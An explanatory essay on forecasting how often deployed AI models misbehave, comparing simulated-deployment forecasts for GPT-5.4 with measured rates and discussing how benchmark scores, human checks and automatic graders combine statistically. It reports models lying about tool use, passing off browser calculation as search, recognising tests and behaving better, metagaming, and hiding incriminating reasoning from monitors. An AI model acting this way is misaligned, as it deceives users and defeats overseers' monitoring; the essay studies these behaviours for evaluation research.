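OpenAI already had a standard test for disallowed content, built from prompts in real conversations where earlier models had answered badly. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21% of the harassment prompts. In deployment, the grader flagged 63 of every 100,000 replies for harassment, about 1/330 of the test rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that error rates on this test "are not representative of average production traffic".

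As with the maintainers' decisions, a regression on past models can correct for a steady gap. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of nine categories,

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β,

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then put GPT-5.4's test result into it. This is just what a buyer would do to turn a benchmark score into an error rate for one system.

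With only three models, the multiplier for a 95% prediction interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so most of the intervals would be too wide to use.

The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes such as fraud, was far too low for GPT-5.4. The three earlier models failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the test prompts, and their rates in use were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts. Since zero has no logarithm, the researchers add half a failure to every count, and GPT-5.4's forecast depended heavily on that half. The line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4, only slightly below the previous model's 13.2.

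For extremism, none of the four models failed any prompt, so the test gave no information about how they differed. The regression predicted a rate of 0.1 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 4.6. The plain average of the three earlier rates, about 1, would have been closer. In the other seven categories, the regression was off by at most about a factor of two.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

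The researchers registered their first forecasts publicly in early March 2026, around the time of the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI therefore didn't have all the final forecasts when it decided to release the model. The more realistic simulation didn't improve every forecast. For harassment, the forecast fell from about 47 per 100,000 in the system card to 36.5, while the measured rate was 63.4.

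The table shows the number of flagged replies per 100,000 for seven of the 20 categories. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
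| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The method was most accurate for lying about tools. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The method was least accurate for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted a large fall but the rate tripled. The forecast was 17 cases per million replies and the actual rate was 352, about 21 times as high.

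Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the measured rate. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have put 13 of the 20 within a factor of two. The median error was about 1.5-fold either way.

The simulation is better at predicting whether a fault will become more or less common. Across three releases and the nine categories that the difficult prompts cover, fault rates changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the test scores never changed. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

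For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither was much better than a coin toss. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. But a developer mostly needs a warning of large increases, and a wrong forecast about whether a rate goes from 11.3 to 11.4 matters little.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the same comparison as 92% against 54%. It doesn't mention the forecast of no change, which gives no direction but is much harder to beat when predicting the rate.

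### Why a correlation of 0.91 flatters the forecasts

Williams and colleagues computed the correlation from the logarithms of 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates, 20 for each of the three releases. Logarithms suit rates that differ so much, but most of the differences are between categories. Models fabricate facts far more often than they praise extremists, and anybody who knows that can make forecasts that correlate highly with the measured rates without testing the new model.

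Suppose, with invented figures, that the categories' usual rates have a standard deviation of 0.63 on a scale of base-10 logarithms, where one unit is a factor of ten. Each new model's rates differ from the usual ones by a further 0.3. The total standard deviation is √(0.63² + 0.3²), or 0.7. Now let the forecast for every model be the category's usual rate. The residual standard deviation is 0.3, and the correlation is

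r = √(1 − (0.3/0.7)²) = 0.90.

This forecast contains no information about the new model, so within any one category it would be the same for every release, however much the models differed.

It also leaves a wide range. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.3 = 0.59 either way on the log scale, a factor of 3.9. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the rate could plausibly be anything from 2.6 to 39 per 100,000. Without any forecast the factor would be 24, so the PIR is 57% on the log scale. But the wider range assumes that the forecaster doesn't know whether the fault is fabricated facts or extremism, which any developer would know.

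The real figures are similar. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 0.65 on the log scale. They correlate at 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and at 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates.

We can remove the differences between categories by correlating changes instead of rates. For each category, we compare the simulation's predicted change from GPT-5.2 with the actual change, both on the log scale. The correlation is only 0.39, which corresponds to a PIR of 8%. Without the calculator hacking category, it is 0.73. Neither figure is precise, since removing one category out of 20 changes the result that much. Both are probably a little high, because any error in GPT-5.2's measured rate affects both changes and makes them look more alike.

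### Which forecast was better depends on how errors count

How much a forecast reduces the error of the best simple alternative, here the previous model's rate, is a fairer measure than r. The typical error (the root mean square on the log scale) is 2.4-fold for the simulation and 2.1-fold for the previous rate, so the simulation is worse. If we exclude calculator hacking, the simulation's typical error falls to 1.7-fold while the previous rate's stays at 2.1-fold, so the simulation is clearly better.

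The researchers had registered a different rule, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a forecast made the observed counts. For rare faults, the penalty for forecasting a rate p when the true rate is q is approximately

q × ln(q/p) − q + p.

For misses of the same ratio, the penalty grows in proportion to how common the fault is. Fabricated facts were forecast at 127.2 per 100,000 and observed at 322.3, a 2.5-fold miss with a penalty of about 104 units. Calculator hacking was forecast at 1.7 and observed at 35.2, a 21-fold miss with a smaller penalty of 73. The 3.5-fold miss on extremism adds only 2.5 units. The rule suits someone who wants to predict the total number of bad replies. It is less suitable for someone who worries most about extremism, which is rare but may do more harm per reply.

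By this rule the simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average. It had a small average lead until the researchers corrected a typing error. They had first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a poor forecast.

They also report that the simulation was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. This split is less informative than it looks, because using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, so its error is the change itself. Selecting categories with large changes therefore selects those where that forecast did badly.

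The simulation forecast more accurately than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories. The registered test gives p = 0.047, so a lead this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if the methods were equally good. The researchers found and fixed a mistake in the difficult-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmed. With the original forecasts from March, p was 0.13. The average lead comes mostly from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism.

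### Where the errors came from

To find the sources of error, Williams and colleagues reran the simulation after the release with GPT-5.4's own conversations. Because these contain the requests GPT-5.4 really received, any difference between the simulated and measured rates must come from the simulation or from chance. The researchers call this difference environment error. The rest of the forecast's error comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations, in which people may have asked for different things.

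The two errors multiply and can partly cancel. If the simulation lowers a fault's estimated rate by a factor of three and the old conversations raise it by a factor of two, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect one, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software that served users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because software differences are easier to fix than errors caused by future user requests, which engineers can't know in advance. But the researchers reached this explanation after the fact, and only another release could show whether the large errors are gone.

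Rates also changed during a model's deployment, and in the typical category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the model's instructions after release may explain part of this variation. The researchers conclude that they should have sampled only the most recent conversations. They measured GPT-5.4's outcomes from one to three weeks after release, and a forecast that was right for those weeks could be wrong by the summer.

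Coding agents are harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could also cause the damage being forecast. The researchers instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. They then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time before these additions and 49.5% after them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulations that GPT-5.4 can barely tell from real records may still give the wrong error rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the rates for GPT-5.4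 replaying its own tasks as right "just about, within error bars".

### Comparing one simulation with another

OpenAI has since changed how it reports the forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compares simulated rates for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with simulated rates for GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's measured rates. If simulation halves the apparent rate of a fault for both models, the bias cancels in the ratio of the two rates.

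We can use the published figures to apply the same idea to GPT-5.4, multiplying GPT-5.2's measured rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's measured rate was 56.0. The corrected forecast is therefore 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's measured rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. The next table compares four forecasts in the nine categories of disallowed content that have all four.

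| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Median error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 1.9-fold | 5.2-fold |
| Previous model's rate | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Simulation | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Previous rate × ratio of simulations | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |

The combined forecast has the lowest error on both measures. This is plausible because it starts from the best simple forecast and uses the simulation only to predict the change. But nine categories from one release are weak evidence, and calculator hacking isn't among them. The forecast from difficult prompts ranks last, even though it is the only one here that OpenAI designed as a safety test. Two of the nine categories account for most of its large typical error.

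Nobody has yet repeated the check on a later model. By the time OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card in June 2026, it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. It did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was 1.2-fold.

The changes in measurement also make the published rates hard to compare. In April, OpenAI forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment rules. In June, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 85% lower. Most of that drop probably comes from the new procedure, because OpenAI reported in the June card no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it measured both in the same way.

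### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations. An outside researcher could use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues had their models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts from public chats were right about which would have the higher rate of a fault.

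*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the measured rate. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, that range runs from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

They also computed a correlation that differences between categories can't inflate. For each category, they ranked the five models by their rates on WildChat and by their rates in use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is lower than 0.65 but better evidence that the public chats contain information about individual models. With only five models, the correlation for each category is very uncertain, but the average over 18 categories is unlikely to be due to chance.

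The errors were far larger, about 37 times on average, in the six categories most tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools and fabricating facts. People in 2023 rarely asked chatbots to use tools or act as agents, so the old chats give a new model few opportunities to fail in these ways. The grader uses a model's private reasoning, or chain of thought, to judge deception, and outsiders can't normally read it. In the original study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these faults from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

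Public chats allow comparisons between developers' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misbehaviour, and their WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this. Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke rare and dangerous behaviour, while WildChat's prompts are ordinary, so both rankings may mostly reflect a model's general quality. Nobody outside the other companies knows how often their models misbehave in use, so the correlation is again between two tests.

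### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations may also cause less evaluation awareness than ordinary tests do. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better, the test understates how often it will misbehave in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of replies when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, its failure rate on the test is 0.11%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 0.96%, nearly nine times higher. A regression on past models could correct for this gap if it were constant. But suppose the previous model behaved identically except that it recognised only half of the test prompts. Its failure rate on the test would have been 0.55%, about five times the new model's, even though the two models misbehave equally often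 in use.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation by whether it came from a test. The other two used AI monitors that read the model's reasoning. One flagged statements that the conversation was a test of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other flagged any reasoning about how somebody might grade or supervise the model, which the researchers call metagaming.

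| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.2–27% | 62–76% |
| Capability tests | 99–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

By all three measures, the simulation resembles real use far more than the alignment tests do. The first column shows only that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about this while it worked. The second column is closer to measuring that, but the 27% comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. In most of the other alignment tests, the model mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of cases.

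Models were slightly less likely to suspect a test in the simulation than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that real users' tools sometimes fail or behave strangely, which makes a model suspect a test. A simulation without these faults would then raise slightly less suspicion than real use.

None of this shows how much a model's awareness of being tested contributed to the poor forecasts from the difficult prompts. Those prompts also come from real conversations, so a model may not recognise them as a test, and the regression had enough other problems to explain its errors.

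Newer models may make the forecasts harder to trust even when the conversations are realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitors depend on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from missed misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found more evaluation awareness in Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way.

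## How many direct checks a benchmark score is worth

Once a system is in use, a company can measure its error rate directly by having reviewers grade a random sample of its outputs. These checks use the company's own tasks and standard of what counts as wrong, so the company doesn't have to assume the system resembles other systems. But if each check takes five minutes, 100 checks take about a working day. A benchmark score costs the buyer almost nothing, and we can calculate how many checks it replaces.

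### The exchange rate

Suppose a buyer expects a system's error rate to be about p, with a standard deviation of s. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to express such a belief as a number of observations. This number is the sample size at which an estimate from the data alone would be as uncertain as the belief.

If the true rate is θ, the share of mistakes among N checked outputs has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/N. The buyer doesn't know θ, so we average over the belief. The average of θ is p and the average of θ² is p² + s², which makes the average variance (p(1 − p) − s²)/N. Setting this equal to s² gives

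N = p(1 − p)/s² − 1.

In the invented population with an average error rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 6 points, N is 0.16/0.0036 − 1, or about 43. A buyer who knows only that a system comes from this population can predict its error rate about as well as someone who knows only the results of checking 43 of its outputs.

We replace s² with s²(1 − r²), the variance that remains once we know a score with a correlation of r. The table shows the results for a system with an average score, whose predicted error rate stays at 20%. The last three columns show the typical 95% margin in percentage points before and after direct checks.

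| What the buyer knows | Worth in checks | Added by the score | No checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population only | 43 | – | ±11.8 | ±6.5 | ±2.4 |
| Score, r = 0.5 | 58 | 15 | ±10.2 | ±6.2 | ±2.4 |
| Score, r = 0.73 | 94 | 51 | ±8.0 | ±5.6 | ±2.4 |
| Score, r = 0.9 | 233 | 190 | ±5.1 | ±4.3 | ±2.2 |

At r = 0.73, the score saves about four hours of reviewing per system, which isn't much for a system that a company will use for a year. But for ten candidates it saves 510 checks, or more than 42 hours, so it makes sense to draw up a shortlist from scores and check only the finalists directly.

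Uncertainty about the correlation makes the score's worth uncertain too. In the planning track of the agent competition, the correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.87. A benchmark with that correlation would add about 40 checks here, with an interval from 7 to 138. Estimating the average, the spread and the correlation also required someone to grade outputs from many systems, and each of those grades gives the buyer less information than a grade of the buyer's own system. Neuenschwander and colleagues make the same point about clinical trials. Because trials differ, patients from past trials provide only as much information as a smaller number of new patients.

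Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, similarly calculate how many survey responses a conventional statistical method would need to predict facts about people in an American household survey as well as GPT-4 does. It would need at least 590 responses for whether somebody owns a home and at least 17 for hourly wages, but a single response might be enough for smoking. The number of direct checks a benchmark score is worth probably varies as much from one kind of work to another.

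### Combining the score with 100 checks

If the belief follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, we can treat it as a set of earlier checks:

combined estimate = (N × predicted rate + n × observed rate)/(N + n),

where n is the number of direct checks. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.73 and predicts 20%, and reviewers then find 12 mistakes in 100 outputs. The combined estimate is (94 × 20% + 100 × 12%)/194, or about 16%, with a margin of 5 points. The checks alone would give 12%, with a margin of 6 points. A buyer who can accept an error rate of up to 15% might approve the system on the checks alone, but would probably want more checks after taking the score into account.

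Medical researchers already combine evidence this way. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of the drug secukinumab in which 24 patients received the drug and only six received a placebo, because the researchers could also use placebo results from eight earlier trials.

The danger is that the new system may not belong to the old population. Suppose the score predicts a 20% error rate, but the buyer's tasks are much harder than those in the old data and the true rate is 35%. The next table shows the combined estimate if the checks find mistakes at exactly the true rate.

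| Direct checks | Estimate with r = 0.5 | Estimate with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 29.5% | 24.5% |
| 1,000 | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| 10,000 | 34.9% | 34.7% |

The benchmark with the better correlation does more harm, because the buyer gives it more weight. After 100 checks, the upper end of its 95% range is about 29%, well below the true rate. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) likewise reports that, in general, a more confident prior belief helps when it roughly agrees with the data and hurts when it strongly conflicts with them. With enough checks, neither the mistake nor the score has much effect on the estimate.

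A buyer can often notice the problem early. With r = 0.9, 100 checks should usually find between about 11 and 29 mistakes, so finding 35 gives the buyer good reason to doubt the prediction and perhaps drop the score. Alternatively, the buyer could start with a belief that has heavier tails than a bell curve. Neuenschwander and colleagues note that such a belief loses influence as its conflict with the data grows.

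### Clustered checks and old checks

The formulas so far treat every check as independent. But reviewers often grade whole conversations, or everything from one department, and a system that makes an error with one user will probably make another with the same user. As with Kohli's nine AI judges, correlated checks give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For groups of m checks with correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of checks is the actual number divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

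With 25 checks per user and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 checks spread across 40 users are worth about 294 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which results within a group are identical and each group counts as one observation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With about 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones.

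The correlation within groups is also hard to estimate when there are few users. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time, with about 30 texts from each of 20 people. Intervals adjusted for the design effect contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. Also adjusting them for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. The simplest remedy is to check one output from each of many users.

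Checks also go out of date when a developer changes the model or its instructions. After the 100 checks above, the buyer's estimate of the error rate was worth 194 checks and had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If updates typically move the error rate by 3 points in either direction, the standard deviation after an update is √(2.6² + 3²), or 4.0 points, which is worth only about 83 checks at the same exchange rate. Even unlimited checks of the old version would be worth no more than about 150 of the new one. OpenAI's measured rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week while a model was in use, so a company should probably check a few outputs every week instead of doing all its checks at the start.

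### When 300 checks find nothing

If a system's error rate is 1%, the chance that 299 independent checks all come back clean is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. After about 300 clean checks, a company can therefore rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean checks is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass a test of 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time. Clustering raises the limit. If the 300 checks came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the limit would be nearly 2%.

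*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem with real models. With 1,024 graded outputs, direct sampling found no failures in most of its cases. Importance sampling can help. Researchers make failures more frequent, then weight each one down to correct for the increase. But if the altered model still rarely produces the relevant failures, the estimate can be far too low, or far too high if one such failure appears and dominates the result.

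When errors are rare, even a crude forecast can replace many direct checks. When OpenAI used the previous model's error rates to predict GPT-5.4's, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.1. An estimate based on k observed mistakes has a relative error of roughly 1/√k, so the forecast was about as accurate as an estimate based on two mistakes. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, finding two mistakes takes about 20,000 graded replies.

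### Many automatic grades and a few human ones

A company can have an AI model grade far more outputs than people could, but the grader will make mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. If the true error rate is 20%, it flags 22% of outputs (0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%), which is close because the bad outputs it misses partly offset the good ones it flags. If the true rate is 2%, it flags 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Grading more outputs wouldn't correct either figure.

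Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate)/(catch rate − false-flag rate).

For the first example, this gives (22% − 5%)/(90% − 5%), or 20%. People have to grade some of the same outputs to estimate the catch rate and the false-flag rate. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and their results need the same correction if their error rates are known.

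Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades without estimating the grader's error rates separately:

estimate = share flagged among all outputs + average of (human grade − automatic grade) among the outputs people checked,

where a grade is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose the AI grader flags 22% of 10,000 outputs. People check another 100 and find 18 mistakes, while the grader flags 21 of those 100. The estimate is 22% − 3%, or 19%. If the grader is too strict or too lenient, the second term corrects for that on average.

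A refined version multiplies the automatic grades by a weight that makes the estimate as precise as possible. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that, with many automatic grades, this reduces the number of human grades needed for a given precision by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic grades on individual outputs. For the grader above, ρ is 0.82, so 67% fewer human grades are needed, and 100 human grades combined with the automatic ones are as informative as about 306 human grades alone. So r² is sometimes the right number to quote. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of checks needed by 25%, although it shortens an interval by only 13%.

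This correlation is across one system's outputs, while a benchmark's is across systems. A benchmark score adds a fixed number of checks, such as 51, however many the company does itself, whereas a good grader multiplies the company's checks. But at a true error rate of 2%, most of the outputs the same grader flags are good, so its ρ² is only 0.23. With that ρ², 100 human grades are worth only about 129.

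Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method by estimating differences in quality between translation systems on six sets of machine translations that people had already graded. When they used only the scores from one automatic grader, their 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined automatic scores with human grades contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human grades alone. They also found that it was usually better to give both systems the same inputs. With human grades alone, using different inputs for each system raised the variance by between 16% and 181%, depending on the data set.

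Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, go further and restrict the grader's error rates to a plausible range based on the human grades. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they treated confident and unconfident grades separately. However, the method introduces some bias if the range is wrong.

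All of these methods still need human grades. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that prediction-powered inference helps only above a minimum number of human grades, which depends on the correlation, and that it makes the estimate worse if the correlation is zero. The human grades must also come from the same kind of outputs as the automatic ones. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the outputs differ, while the 1978 correction still works if the grader's two error rates stay the same. A new model could easily change those rates by making mistakes that are harder to spot.

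### When a benchmark is the only evidence

Before release, a system has produced no outputs in real use to check. A developer with access to old conversations can replay them through the system, and a buyer can try it on last month's work, but a new developer or a company with a new kind of product may have only test scores.

Severe rare failures are another case, because a company can't wait for several disasters to estimate their rate. Passing a safety benchmark may not reveal much about that rate either. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts places no upper limit on failures in use unless there is reason to think the test resembles that use. In a comparison with 9,089 real user queries, prompts from two safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of the queries weren't attacks, though, so the benchmark prompts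 may still resemble real attacks.

Tests that probe harder for failures can provide stronger evidence than more prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. But using expert attackers this way requires measuring their success rate on models known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report that rate.

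Sometimes people can't judge an AI system's outputs in time, or at all. A company may not know for ten years whether investment advice was good, and reviewers may not be able to follow a long scientific argument. A benchmark can use old questions whose answers are now known, so it may be the best evidence available. But without graded outputs from deployed systems, nobody can measure the correlation between benchmark scores and real-world error rates, which is needed to calculate how many direct checks a score is worth.
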